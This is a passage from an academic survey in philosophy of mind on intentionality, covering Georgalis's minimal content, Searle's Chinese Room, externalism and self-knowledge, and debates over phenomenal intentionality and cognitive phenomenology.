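Georgalis claims special access only to m. The chemist knew that she was thinking about phlogiston, but she could not tell from her thoughts alone whether it existed. As soon as she learned that it did not, she would have changed how she conceived of her subject, so people never notice their own two contents diverging while they diverge.

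Horst asks why Georgalis draws the distinction only for the subject of a thought. If Jones believes that the stuff in his glass is water, being water is what he attributes to the stuff, and his conception of water may differ from a chemist's, just as it does when he thinks that water is delicious. Georgalis replies that it is enough for the predicate F to be true or false of whichever subject we consider. This does not answer Horst, because Jones and the chemist may disagree about what it takes for F to be true of anything.

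Minimal content is narrow, but Georgalis denies that functional role fixes it. He imagines theorists who work with the same axioms, which are true both of numbers and of certain sets. A learned them as a theory of numbers, and B as a theory of sets. A and B are equally skilled and write the same symbols in the same order, yet A is thinking about numbers and B about sets. C also learned the axioms as a theory of numbers and is very bad at proofs, but she knows as well as A does that she is thinking about numbers. D knows both interpretations and switches between them at will. E has learned only the rules for manipulating the symbols, and for her they are not about anything.

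Adding causal links with the surroundings does not obviously help the functionalist here, because neither numbers nor sets cause anything. But the example does not show that A and B have the same functional organisation. Joe Lau points out in *Mind, Language, and Subjectivity*, a review of Georgalis's second book, that only B would agree that the theory is about sets. What A and B would say if asked is part of the functional role of their states, and so is their earlier training. Georgalis notes that we could program a computer to display the word "number" when asked the right question, without this giving us any reason to think that its symbols meant anything to it. That may be right, but it would show only that being disposed to give the right answer is not enough for having a content, not that A and B are functionally alike.

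### Why Georgalis rejects phenomenal intentionality

Georgalis rejects the view that aboutness comes from phenomenal character, although the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on phenomenal intentionality lists him among those who defend it or something close to it. In *The fiction of phenomenal intentionality* (2003) he accepts that consciousness must have something to do with aboutness, but argues that the phrase "what it is like" applies to sensory states and to intentional states in importantly different ways. What it is like to have a toothache is central to its being a toothache. When D switches from numbers to sets, she knows which she is thinking about, but on Georgalis's view no distinctive feel separates the two thoughts. Others, such as David Pitt, argue from the same kind of self-knowledge that thoughts must have their own phenomenal character.

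Lau thought that Georgalis could not explain how people know their minimal contents. If no experience comes with these contents, Lau suggested, perhaps people are conscious only of the words and images in which they think. In *Dr. Georgalis Review Response*, Georgalis replied indignantly that he had always insisted people have direct conscious access to these contents, and that Lau was equating "conscious" with "qualitative".

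Georgalis's position has the advantage of avoiding Kripke's headache example, because he says that being aware of a minimal content is just knowing, without inference, what the content represents, rather than noticing a special feeling. But he says very little about what this knowledge consists in, and he refuses on principle to say what kind of thing a minimal content is. Lau asks what minimal content could supervene on, if not functional properties, and whether Georgalis can call it narrow without an answer. Horst thinks the disagreement with the phenomenal theorists is partly unnecessary, because many of them never restricted "phenomenal" to sensory feelings.

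### Searle's room

Searle sorts the things we describe as being about something into three groups. Maya's thought that it is raining has intrinsic intentionality, which many philosophers call original intentionality, because it is about rain whether or not anyone interprets it. If she writes "it is raining" on a slip of paper, the marks, like the lecturer's Xs, have derived intentionality, which they get from the people who use them. When people say a thermometer thinks it is cold, they are describing as-if intentionality, which for Searle is not intentionality at all.

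In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines a man who speaks English but no Chinese, locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. The book lists which strings of characters to pass out when other strings come in, and the man follows the rules by the characters' shapes. Chinese speakers outside are sending in questions and getting sensible answers, but he does not know that the strings are questions and answers. Searle argues that a computer running a program would do only what the man does, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

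Block's conversation machine did hardly any processing, but the rules in Searle's room can be as intricate as a functionalist likes, and the man following them still understands no Chinese. The usual reply is that he is only one part of a larger system, which does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Others suggest connecting the room to cameras and limbs, but from the man's point of view the cameras would only deliver more symbols.

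Neither side has persuaded the other. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett complained that Searle had been repeating the example for fifteen years without answering its critics in detail. The man's ignorance does not by itself prove that the system understands nothing, since Maya understands English although none of her neurons does. The memorised version is harder to dismiss, but a functionalist can say that the man's head then contains two sets of mental states, only one of which he can report. But the man does know, without inference, that the symbols mean nothing to him. Georgalis thinks his theorist E makes this point better, because understanding comes in degrees and philosophers disagree about what it is, whereas E either is thinking about numbers or is not.

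### Must every belief be able to become conscious?

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, gives a more general argument, based on what he calls aspectual shape. We always think of a thing under some aspect. Someone may want water without wanting H₂O, for example, and the aspect is essential to the state. From this he tries to derive the Connection Principle, according to which every unconscious intentional state must be accessible in principle to consciousness. His steps are roughly these:

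1. Intrinsic intentionality differs from as-if intentionality, and only the intrinsic kind is mental.
2. All intrinsically intentional states have aspectual shape.
3. Facts about behaviour or the brain can never completely characterise an aspectual shape.
4. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists but facts about the brain.
5. So an unconscious intentional state can only be a state that could be a conscious thought or experience.
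6. So the unconscious mind consists of features of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts.

When Maya is on the phone and not thinking about the weather, she still counts as believing that it is raining, because the belief could come to mind. People do not count as believing rules they could never become aware of. Searle thinks psychologists and linguists, who attribute such rules to people, should explain patterns of behaviour by brain mechanisms, and the survival of the patterns by their usefulness, just as Darwin's followers stopped explaining plants' behaviour by what plants were trying to do.

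Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, accepts the principle but denies that Searle has proved it. To reach step 5, Searle must assume that Maya's brain state while she is on the phone is not enough to give her belief an aspectual shape. This may mean only that the facts about her brain do not logically entail the aspect. In that case, her brain might still produce a state with that aspect as a matter of natural law, and we need not mention consciousness. Or it may mean that her brain does not produce such a state. If brains never do, they don't produce conscious states with aspects either, but Searle thinks they do. If brains fail to do so only when the state is unconscious, Searle has assumed what he was trying to prove.

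It is also unclear whether the mere possibility of a conscious thought could do what Searle needs. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that being potentially conscious does not preserve an aspectual shape the way being actually conscious does. Suppose Maya, still talking, picks up her umbrella on the way out. We explain this by her current belief that it is raining, under that aspect. Her brain's ability to cause a conscious thought with the right aspect later does not seem to explain what her brain is already doing.

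In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore ask what it means to say that a state "could be" conscious. Suppose speakers of English unconsciously accept some rule of grammar. Linguists consciously accept the same rule, so states with that content can certainly be conscious. To rule out unconscious grammar, Searle must mean that the very state in the speaker's head could have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt that we can always make sense of this. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, on one theory, its representation in your brain is active but below the threshold for consciousness. Once it crosses the threshold, it has quite different effects on your other states and on what you do. If a state's identity depends partly on its causal powers, the state below the threshold may not be one that could have been above it. Similarly, if Paul Revere had whispered that the British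 were coming, his whisper would have had the same content as his famous shout, but it probably could not have been that shout.

Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical. They also grant that a creature incapable of consciousness plausibly couldn't have intentional states. Cognitive scientists can accept that, since the unconscious states they describe belong to people who are conscious for much of the day. But Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle never explains why aboutness should depend on consciousness rather than on something like the humidity.

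Martin Davies proposes, as a compromise, that there are several kinds of aboutness. Conscious thoughts may have a kind that depends on consciousness, while the states that vision scientists posit have a kind that does not. Robert Van Gulick tries instead to explain in functional terms why thoughts seem to have their content for the thinker. When Maya thinks about rain, she can move at once to thoughts of puddles, umbrellas and the washing on the line. Van Gulick thinks that her immediate grasp of what she is thinking about consists largely in such rapid and orderly transitions. Against this, Georgalis cites the case of C, who fumbles every proof but knows that her subject is numbers. But C can presumably still count and tell numbers from other things, and Georgalis admits that it is unclear how much of this ability she could lose.

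### How does Oscar know that he is thinking about water?

If Putnam is right, the liquid in Oscar's lakes helps to make his thought one about water rather than twin water. Yet Oscar seems to know what he is thinking without testing any liquid. How can he, when everything would seem the same to him if he were thinking about twin water?

Burge answered in 1988 by looking at judgements such as "I am thinking that water is wet". In making this judgement, Oscar also thinks the thought that it is about. Whatever gives the word "water" its content in the thought gives it the same content in the judgement. On Earth both are about water, and on Twin Earth both would be about twin water, so the judgement is true either way. Oscar does not need to know which conditions gave his thought its content, just as he does not need to know optics to see a tree.

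The answer covers only the thought a person is having now, which is less than we might want. Oscar cannot be wrong when he judges that he is thinking that water is wet, because making that judgement involves thinking it. But he could be wrong in judging that he believes it, or that he thought it yesterday. Georgalis also accuses Burge of conflating the ability to tell one's thought apart from others with the ability to explain it. Someone who has no idea how mercury fits into the periodic table can still know that he is thinking about mercury and not lead.

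Paul Boghossian pressed the worry about memory. Suppose that people secretly carry the sleeping Oscar to Twin Earth and leave him there for years. He notices nothing, but as he talks to the locals and drinks what is in their lakes, his thoughts slowly come to be about twin water. Then they take him home, and later back again. Each time he says he is thinking about what he calls "water", and by Burge's argument he is right. Finally they tell him about the journeys and ask what he was thinking about on a certain day some years ago. He cannot say. Boghossian reasons as follows:

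1. If Oscar once knew what he was thinking, and has forgotten nothing, he still knows it.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He does not know now whether his thought was about water or twin water.
4. So he did not know at the time.

Defenders of Burge usually attack the opening premise, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. For example, you may know that the bird in the garden is a robin until someone tells you that a film crew has been putting out mechanical ones. You then no longer know it, even if yours is real. Oscar could likewise lose something he used to know when he learns about the journeys. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens proposed in 1994 that knowing what you are thinking is different from knowing whether two of your thoughts have the same content, and that externalists should give up only the claim that we always know the latter without investigation. This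 concession seems reasonable, though it leaves Oscar with rather limited knowledge of his own thoughts.

Georgalis would say that Oscar always knew his minimal content, the clear liquid in the lakes as he conceived it, but never had special access to whether the liquid was H₂O or XYZ. This describes Oscar's situation well, but so does Chalmers's account of epistemic content, which the twins also share, and Chalmers does not claim that this content is impossible to discover from the outside.

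### Dennett's starting point

Dennett starts from the third-person world of the physical sciences. Georgalis quotes him as saying, "I bet we can see more and better if we start here". Dennett's method, which he calls heterophenomenology, still uses what people say about their own minds. An investigator records everything Maya says about her thoughts and treats it as an accurate account of how things seem to her. Scientists then investigate what really goes on in her and why it seems that way, and they may find that she is wrong about what goes on. The argument for this method is that other people can check the results. Someone who appeals to what is obvious from the inside has little to say to a reader who introspects and does not find it.

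Dennett also denies that anything has original intentionality. An American drinks machine goes into a certain state when someone puts in a quarter. If we ship the machine to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the same state will come to mean that someone has put in that coin. Nothing inside the machine settles which coin its state is about, and everyone agrees that this depends on how people use the machine. Dennett thinks that Oscar on his travels is in the same position. He also imagines a robot built to protect someone's frozen body for several centuries. The robot will have to make its own plans, though any meaning they have derives from its owner's purposes. But natural selection built us, so to speak, to preserve our genes, so if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

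Searle can reply that a robot's builder has purposes to pass on and natural selection has none, so our intentionality cannot derive from selection. Dennett would agree that selection has no thoughts, but he concludes that there was never a special kind of intentionality to pass on. In his view, the robot's states and ours are about things in the only sense there is, the one that makes the intentional stance work.

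Georgalis responds by insisting on the datum. Berkeley denied that material substance exists, but he took great trouble to explain why we still cannot walk through walls, which is why Samuel Johnson did not refute him by kicking a stone. Somebody who denies that people have special access to their thoughts must similarly explain why they seem to have it. This demand is fair, but heterophenomenology is designed to produce such explanations, so the demand is not yet an objection to Dennett.

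### Two kinds of aboutness or two ways of knowing?

Maya can tell with her eyes shut that her arm is raised, while her neighbour has to look. Both know the same fact about the same arm. Perhaps her special access to her thoughts is similar, and she and her neighbour know about a single kind of content in different ways.

The cases in which minimal and objective content diverge do not refute this suggestion. As Lau says, we can describe how Sam conceives of the kumquat by saying he believes there is an orange on the table, which is an ordinary report of an ordinary belief. We can likewise say the chemist was thinking about phlogiston. Georgalis himself allows that we can work out from D's behaviour whether she has numbers or sets in mind, though we may get it wrong. So an observer can ascribe minimal contents, and only D's way of knowing her own is special.

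Georgalis could answer that in some cases no outside evidence would settle the matter. He accepts Quine's indeterminacy for observers but denies it for the thinker, who has no doubt that she means rabbits. Lau asks whether the sentence "my word has a determinate meaning" is then true for her and false for everybody else. It should not be, because if Maya is thinking about rabbits and not their undetached parts, that is a fact about her, no matter who can know it. An example would favour two kinds of aboutness only if it involved two people who were alike in every third-person respect but differed in what they had in mind. A and B are not alike in every third-person respect.

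Part of the first-person case remains. Burge can explain why Oscar's judgement about his own thought is true, but only by assuming that the judgement has a content. E could learn to write "I am thinking about numbers" at the right moments without the sentence meaning anything to her. Whether she knew what she was thinking would then depend on whether she was thinking about anything at all, and neither special access nor Burge's argument explains what thinking about something requires.

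## Does conscious experience give thoughts their content?

Georgalis's theorist E, who has learned only the rules for manipulating symbols, could write "I am thinking about numbers" without thinking about anything. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, E lacks a certain kind of experience. On this theory, Maya's thought is about rain because of what it is like for her to think it, and states that involve no experience get their content at least partly from states that do.

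Most philosophers of mind in the late twentieth century thought that pains, itches and colour sensations feel like something but are not about anything, while beliefs and desires are about something but do not feel like anything. Horgan and Tienson (2002) named this view separatism. It was convenient because a separatist could hope to naturalise content without first explaining experience.

### How much content comes from experience?

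Experience constitutes an intentional state when having the experience is all it takes to be in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on phenomenal intentionality, revised in May 2026, uses this idea to distinguish weak, moderate and strong versions of the theory. They compare with the alternatives as follows:

| View | How experience and content are related | Could a person's state have content that owes nothing to experience? |
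|---|---|---|
| Separatism | Neither depends on the other | Yes |
| Representationalism | Every experience is an intentional state of some special kind | Yes |
| Weak version | Experience constitutes some intentional states | Yes |
| Moderate version | Experience constitutes some intentional states, and all others depend on these at least in part | No |
| Strong version | Experience constitutes all intentional states | No |

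Most advocates defend the moderate version, because standing beliefs do not seem to be experiences, though David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici have defended strong versions. Even the strong version covers only actual intentional states, so it allows that some merely possible creature might represent things without having any experiences.

Representationalists such as Dretske also reject separatism, but they usually explain experience in terms of content. On their view, what it is like for Maya to see a tomato consists in what her visual system represents, and a tracking theory can explain how it represents that. If experience reduces to content, content cannot also reduce to experience. But someone could hold that certain experiences and certain intentional states are the same thing without claiming that either explains the other. Many phenomenal intentionality theorists are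 representationalists in this sense.

Representationalism implies the weak version, since if every experience is an intentional state, then some intentional states are experiences. So the weak version is widely accepted, but it settles little. The harder questions are whether experience explains intentionality, rather than the other way round, and whether it can account for the contents of thoughts as well as perceptions.

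### Does an experience represent anything by itself?

Horgan and Tienson begin with perception, because everyone agrees that seeing and touching involve experience. When you see a red pen on a table, you see the red as belonging to the pen, not as a feature of your own mind, and you see the pen as located in front of you. Even a pain seems to be somewhere in the body, which is why people can feel pain in an amputated foot. Horgan and Tienson conclude that we cannot separate what these experiences are like from what they present.

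Charles Siewert argued for this in 1998 from the fact that experiences can be accurate or inaccurate. Let S be the experience Maya has when it looks to her as if there is something X-shaped in front of her. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Maya has S, then because of S it looks to her as if there is something X-shaped in front of her.
2. If it looks that way to her, then the way it looks is accurate if there is such a thing there and inaccurate if there is not.
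3. So, because of S, we can assess Maya as accurate or inaccurate.
4. A state that makes such an assessment possible has content.
5. So S has content.

A critic can accept the opening premises and still resist step 3. A stain on a wall may be X-shaped but neither accurate nor inaccurate until someone uses it as a picture. Perhaps S also needs an interpretation, and people supply one so automatically that they never notice. Siewert spends more than twenty pages ruling out possible sources of this interpretation. Brie Gertler objected that he had left out another explanation, that content produces experience. If representing an X-shaped thing in the right way always produced S, S and the content would occur together just as he observed.

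The argument therefore works better against separatism than against representationalism. It is hard to imagine having exactly Maya's experience without it looking to you as if something is there. But representationalists accept this, and disagree only about what explains it.

### Horgan and Tienson's phenomenal duplicates

Horgan and Tienson call two creatures phenomenal duplicates if everything they ever experience is exactly alike. They ask us to consider a duplicate about which we know nothing else. It might be a brain in a vat, or a mind with no body at all. Kriegel similarly imagines a disembodied soul in an otherwise empty world. If Maya is the person whose experiences it shares, the argument goes roughly like this:

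1. The duplicate seems to perceive the same kind of world as Maya does. If each of them seems to see a picture hanging crooked, each experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of the perceiver and it is crooked.
2. The duplicate accepts what it seems to perceive. Its acceptance feels like Maya's and seems to it to have the same causes and effects, so it has perceptual beliefs like hers.
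3. There is also something it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf, or to think that there is beer in the fridge. The duplicate has these experiences too, against the background of the same perceptual beliefs, so it shares many of Maya's other thoughts.
4. So Maya shares a great deal of content with any phenomenal duplicate.
5. We assumed only that their experiences match, so experience alone determines this content.

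Step 1 assumes that experiences with the same phenomenal character have the same content. Block's example of a planet with inverted colours puts this in doubt. Functionalists will object to step 2 because they think a belief must actually have certain causes and effects, whereas a disembodied mind might only seem to itself to act on what it believes. Horgan and Tienson find it intuitively clear that the duplicate's states are beliefs, but this will not persuade a functionalist. Step 3 depends on whether thinking has an experience of its own, and whether that experience is specific enough to distinguish one thought from another.

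The move to step 5 is also questionable. As with Chalmers's argument about physically identical worlds, a perfect match between two kinds of facts does not show that one kind explains the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the conclusion supports only the weak version of the theory, because other intentional states might have nothing to do with experience. Horgan and Tienson defend the moderate version with separate arguments.

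The argument also has to allow for Twin Earth. Horgan and Tienson imagine Alfred and Bertrand looking at two different barns, each saying "That's an old barn". In one sense their statements have different truth conditions, because Alfred's depends on the age of one barn and Bertrand's on the age of the other. In another sense the truth conditions are the same, because each statement is true only if the speaker is looking at a real barn, not stage scenery, and the barn is old. Horgan and Tienson claim only that phenomenal duplicates share truth conditions of this second, narrow kind.

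Horgan and Tienson think that narrow content also determines what could count as the wide content. When you think about Bill Clinton, you presuppose that there is a certain person with that name and various other features. If somebody in your surroundings fits these presuppositions well enough, and you are suitably related to him, your thought refers to him. Your double on Twin Earth makes the same presuppositions but refers to someone else, and a duplicate with no surroundings refers to nobody. If this is right, causal theories don't explain why a thought is about one of its causes rather than another. Horgan and Tienson note that their account resembles Chalmers's account of epistemic content, but they add that the narrow content comes from experience.

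### What could a brain in a vat think about?

A physical duplicate of your brain, kept alive in a vat and stimulated exactly as yours is, would plausibly have experiences like yours. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar says that when he imagines such a brain, he imagines it having pains and other feelings, and also states that represent things to it as his own thoughts represent things to him. But he agrees with Putnam and Burge that what a thought refers to depends on the thinker's surroundings, so he does not think the brain can refer to lemons if it has never had any connection to them.

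To make these claims consistent, Loar distinguishes referring from purporting to refer, which he calls directedness. Suppose someone shows him several indistinguishable lemons, one after another, and he thinks "that's yellow" about each. He then learns that some were hallucinations. All his thoughts presented their objects in the same way and seemed to refer to something, although some did not. Loar concludes that the directedness they share cannot be a relation to a lemon. He thinks we find it in experience and cannot separate it, even in imagination, from how the experience feels.

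An externalist can reply that even a hallucination represents its supposed object as yellow, and so refers to the property of being yellow. If the surroundings help determine which properties we refer to, they also help determine the hallucination's content. Loar accepts that directedness towards particular objects is not enough to answer this reply, and proposes that some concepts of kinds are directed in a similar way. He also considers whether inference and other inner connections could give the brain's thoughts their content without experience, but finds them "too blank".

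Loar concedes so much about reference that he doubts the brain could refer even to spatial relations, because he thinks our concepts of them rely partly on pointing to examples that we see and touch. On this view, the brain's thoughts purport to be about things, but nothing inside it determines what would make them true. Horgan and Tienson hold that their duplicates' thoughts have narrow truth conditions, which seems closer to what we ordinarily mean by content. Farkas thinks that all three concede too much to externalism, and that a theory of intentionality needs no content beyond what experience constitutes.

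Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, questions whether we can imagine what Loar asks us to. Some philosophers think that seeing requires a body actively exploring its surroundings. For them, a visual experience in an isolated brain is no easier to conceive of than one in a box of air. Horgan and Tienson have a partial answer. The surroundings affect what you see only by affecting your sense organs, then your nerves and finally your brain, so the same brain activity should produce the same experience whatever caused it. This makes experience in an isolated brain much more plausible than experience in a box of air, but it does not refute someone who thinks that the surroundings are part of the experience rather than its usual cause.

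Kriegel uses a similar idea to explain how people can think about Bigfoot. It seems that we can represent things that do not exist, that nobody can stand in a relation to what does not exist, and that representing a thing means standing in a relation to it. These claims are inconsistent, and Kriegel rejects the last one. On his view, a thinker can have the property of representing Bigfoot without being related to anything, and he proposes that this property is phenomenal. Other phenomenal intentionality theorists, including Pautz and David Bourget, think that experience is a relation, for instance to abstract properties. They can say that we represent Bigfoot by being related to properties that nothing has.

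### Is there an experience of thinking?

So far the best examples have involved seeing and touching. To extend the theory to Maya's thoughts about democracy, many advocates claim that thinking has its own kind of experience, which philosophers call cognitive phenomenology. They usually make two claims about it:

- It is proprietary, meaning that it does not consist of sensations, images, inner speech or emotions.
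- It is individuative, meaning that thoughts differ in phenomenal character if and only if they differ in content.

The National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010) defends the opposite view, that consciousness occurs only in the senses. It also suggests that brain research might bear on the dispute, because if cognitive phenomenology exists, we might expect the most advanced parts of the brain to show activity that accompanies consciousness.

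Horgan and Tienson use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can mean that going to see relatives is boring or that relatives who come to stay are boring. They think the two readings feel different even if you hear the same sounds in your head. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" at first sounds like a meaningless list, but it sounds different once you realise that "dog" can be a verb and that the sentence has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase catch mice". Galen Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom understands it. Kriegel extends the example to two languages with exactly the same sounds, so that the same report is about a distant war in one language and is a bedtime story in the other.

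The experiences in these cases probably do differ, but sensations and images might account for the difference. You might picture yourself on an aunt's sofa on one reading and her suitcase in your hall on the other. A listener who understands French may feel alarm at the news, and hears words where the other listener hears a stream of noise.

Mendelovici tried to rule out such differences with shapes with so many sides that they look like circles. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million. Suppose someone mistakenly calls chiliagons "megagons". When she looks at a chiliagon and you look at a megagon, you both see what looks like a circle and say "megagon" to yourselves, but you have different thoughts. Any difference between your experiences is presumably due to the thoughts. But nobody has both experiences to compare, so the example does not show that they differ.

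Other examples involve thoughts that seem to come without words or pictures. Siewert describes a friend asking him whether he brought the book. For a moment he has no idea which book she means, then he suddenly knows. Horgan and Tienson mention reaching for a tool you know is in a cabinet while talking about something else. Philosophers who doubt that cognitive phenomenology exists say they notice much less when they have such thoughts, and neither side can show that the other is introspecting badly.

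Wilson made fun of this reliance on introspection by performing what he called "the decisive experiment". He had the thought that George Bush was President of the United States, and noticed sounds and images from a speech he had seen on CNN. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing, or at least nothing to do with Bush. He admitted that he wasn't sure what he had experienced the second time, or even exactly what he had been thinking.

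If he described the two thoughts correctly, they had the same content but differed in phenomenal character. This contradicts the claim that cognitive phenomenology is individuative. It is compatible with the phenomenal intentionality theory, which requires the same experience always to bring the same content but allows different experiences to bring that content too. Several different experiences might each be enough for thinking that Bush is President. The same distinction helps with the question of why seeing a red square feels so unlike thinking about one, which *Finding the Feel* (2016) calls the matching content challenge.

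Wilson also suggests that we may all be "momentary zombies", who now and then have an occurrent thought without any experience. This would be a bigger problem for the theory than his other suggestion. The strong version rules out such thoughts, while a defender of the moderate version could accept them but would have to explain how they get their content from other experiences.

### Knowing what you are thinking

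Pitt offers an argument that does not depend on comparing how sentences sound. He starts from the fact that we can usually know what we are thinking without inferring it from anything, and identifies three abilities that need explaining:

| What Maya can do without inference | Pitt's explanation |
|---|---|
| Tell that she is having a thought, not an itch or a visual image | Thought has its own kind of phenomenal character |
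| Tell one thought from another | Thoughts with different contents feel different |
| Know which thought she is having | The phenomenal character of a thought constitutes its content |

Joseph Levine replies that there is a simpler explanation. Perhaps Maya comes to have, without inference, another state that represents her as thinking what she is thinking. That state would automatically make her aware of what she is thinking, and no special feeling would be necessary. Pitt answers that this works only if cognitive phenomenology is already present.

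Levine's explanation shows that Pitt has not ruled out every alternative. But it relies on the idea that having a state with a certain content makes someone aware of that content. That is not true of all states, since Maya is not aware of what her visual system represents in early processing. Levine still has to explain why it is true of the states he describes, though it is not obvious that a feeling would explain it any better.

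Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet think we can test for phenomenal character by looking for the puzzles it causes. Even if we knew everything that happens in the brain of someone seeing red, it would still seem puzzling why seeing red feels as it does. Frank Jackson illustrated this with Mary, who learns all the physical facts about colour vision in a black-and-white room and still seems to learn something new when she first sees red. Carruthers and Veillet argue that thoughts do not create a similar explanatory gap, and conclude that there is no cognitive phenomenology.

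Alvin Goldman used the same test and got the opposite result. He thinks that someone who had never doubted anything, or never felt disappointed, would learn something new the first time it happened. That is plausible, but bodily feelings might account for it, especially for disappointment. Goldman's examples also concern what it is like to take an attitude. They do not show that doubting whether rabbits have tails feels different from doubting whether dogs do, which is the sort of difference a theory of content needs.

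### Getting by with less experience

The dispute about cognitive phenomenology would matter less if sensory experience could give thoughts their content indirectly. Loar thinks that most thoughts get much of their content from their connections with one another, and that the whole network ultimately depends on experiences that are intrinsically about things. Pautz develops a similar idea using Lewis's theory of interpretation. On his view, what Maya perceives, together with the causal roles of her inner states, settles what it is rational for her to believe, and the best interpretation of her ascribes roughly those beliefs to her. When she hears drumming on the roof, for example, the experience gives her a reason to believe that it is raining, and this is part of what makes it correct to say that she believes it.

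Mendelovici accepts that the experience of thinking is too thin to supply all the contents we ascribe to thoughts, but she counts intentionality as genuine only where experience constitutes it. She says that our richer thoughts have their further contents only in a derived way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common position among advocates is still that the experience of thinking is rich enough to fix a thought's content.

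Pautz's approach seems more promising because it does not need an introspective claim that many people reject. But on his account, inference and rationality almost entirely determine the content of Maya's thoughts about democracy, so a functionalist will want to know why experience is necessary at all. To answer, Pautz has to show that there could be no reasons for belief without experience.

### Bradman and Inverted Earth

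Chalmers thought he could have held his belief that Don Bradman was the greatest cricketer of all time while having a very different experience. Like Wilson's thoughts about Bush, this shows at most that different experiences can accompany the same content. It would be a more serious problem if his actual experience could have accompanied a belief about somebody else. That may well be possible, because a double on Twin Earth could have a different batsman in mind. Horgan and Tienson would say that the two beliefs share a narrow content and that the rest of their content depends on the believers' surroundings.

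Chalmers also called the experience faint. An advocate of cognitive phenomenology could answer that he was noticing only the images and inner words, which could have been different. Pautz could agree that the belief's role in Chalmers's thinking matters a great deal. Chalmers has moved closer to the theory since 1996, and the Stanford Encyclopedia now lists him among those who accept the moderate version or something near it.

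Block tried to describe a case in which content changes while experience stays the same. He first published the example in 1990 and summarises it in *Qualia* (Block 1995). On Inverted Earth everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants use their colour words the other way round, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Suppose kidnappers drug Maya, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes, change the pigments in her skin and leave her in her double's bed on Inverted Earth. When she wakes up, the sky there looks to her just as the sky always has, and everyone agrees with her that it is "blue".

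At first she is wrong, because she still means blue. But Block thinks that after many years of living among the inhabitants she will mean yellow, as they do, and that what her inner states represent will change too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* quotes a comparison that Block took from Martin Davies. If you could recognise Margaret Thatcher before you left, you would at first mistake her double on Inverted Earth for her. But eventually, when you thought "That's Margaret Thatcher", you would be thinking about the double, and you would be right. If Block is correct about colours as well, we get these results:

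| What Maya looks at | What it is like for her | What her experience represents |
|---|---|---|
| The sky on Earth | Like seeing blue | Blue |
| The sky on Inverted Earth, fifty years after she arrives | Like seeing blue | Yellow |
| A lemon on Earth | Like seeing yellow | Yellow |

Her experiences of the two skies feel the same to her but represent different colours, so how an experience feels does not determine its content. Her experiences of the yellow sky and the lemon feel different but both represent yellow, so content does not determine how an experience feels either. If the example works, it counts against representationalism as well as the claim that experiences that feel the same always have the same content.

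One objection is that real colours are not symmetrical enough. People can distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green, so Maya would probably notice the lenses. Block replies that there could be creatures much like us whose colour vision is symmetrical, and that a theory of experience should apply to them too.

A representationalist might say that the content of Maya's experience never changes. If natural selection on Earth gave a state of her visual system the function of detecting blue things, fifty years elsewhere would not change that function. Many externalists have replied to Block by specifying which kind of externalism they accept. But Fiona Macpherson argues that the example is still a problem for those who combine externalism about experience with Putnam's externalism about belief. If only Maya's belief changes, her experience represents the sky as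 blue while she believes it is yellow.

They could avoid this result by saying that colour beliefs get their contents from colour experiences, in which case her belief does not change either. Macpherson suggests that this might be a radical departure from traditional externalism. *Inverted Earth* (2009) disagrees, because traditional externalists claimed only that some contents depend on the surroundings.

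Phenomenal intentionality theorists can accept that the wide content changes and say that the narrow content stays the same. Block responds to appeals to narrow content by asking what purely internal difference, apart from experience, could distinguish an experience of red from an experience of green. Beliefs such as that blood is red can't be the difference, because someone could see colours without having any such beliefs, for example a person who grows up in a room where a computer changes the colour of everything every ten seconds. This is a good answer to functionalists, who need to define the experience by its inner connections, but it doesn't work against Horgan and Tienson, who think the experience itself makes the difference.

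Defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory still have to say what narrow content the experience has on both planets. The experience may represent the sky as having whatever property normally causes such experiences, but colours do not look like hidden causes. Alternatively, it may represent a simple, vivid quality of blueness, of the kind that Mendelovici and Bourget say tracking theories leave out. This second account lets their theory accommodate Inverted Earth, but if no physical object has such a quality, ordinary colour perception is strictly inaccurate on both planets.

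### Is the theory compatible with physicalism?

The phenomenal intentionality theory is compatible with physicalism, because it includes no claim about what experience is. It leads to dualism only if we add, as some do in the debate about determinacy, that the physical facts do not fix content. Experience could even be a kind of tracking, in which case both this theory and a tracking theory would be true.

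Horgan and Tienson could not accept the combination with tracking, because they argue that experience depends only on the brain, and tracking is a relation to the surroundings. A physicalist who agrees with them has to identify experience with something internal. Loar shows one way to defend this against Jackson's argument about Mary. He thinks that when she first sees red, she gains a new concept, based on recognising the experience from the inside, but that the concept picks out a physical property she already knew about. We can then explain why the connection between brain and experience seems puzzling without supposing that experience is non-physical.

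Horgan and Tienson are less optimistic. They think nobody has explained why any brain process feels the way it does, and that separatists underestimated the problem by thinking it concerned only sensations. If experience gives thoughts their content, we also need to explain why a brain state is directed at one thing and not another. Physicalism could still be true, but we could no longer hope to naturalise belief first and deal with experience later.

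The theory does not settle whether a zombie would believe anything. On Chalmers's inflationary concept of belief, a zombie has only pseudobeliefs. But the moderate version of the theory covers only states that actually exist, so a defender could consistently hold that all our beliefs depend on experience and that a zombie would have beliefs of some other kind.

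## Can there be beliefs without experience?

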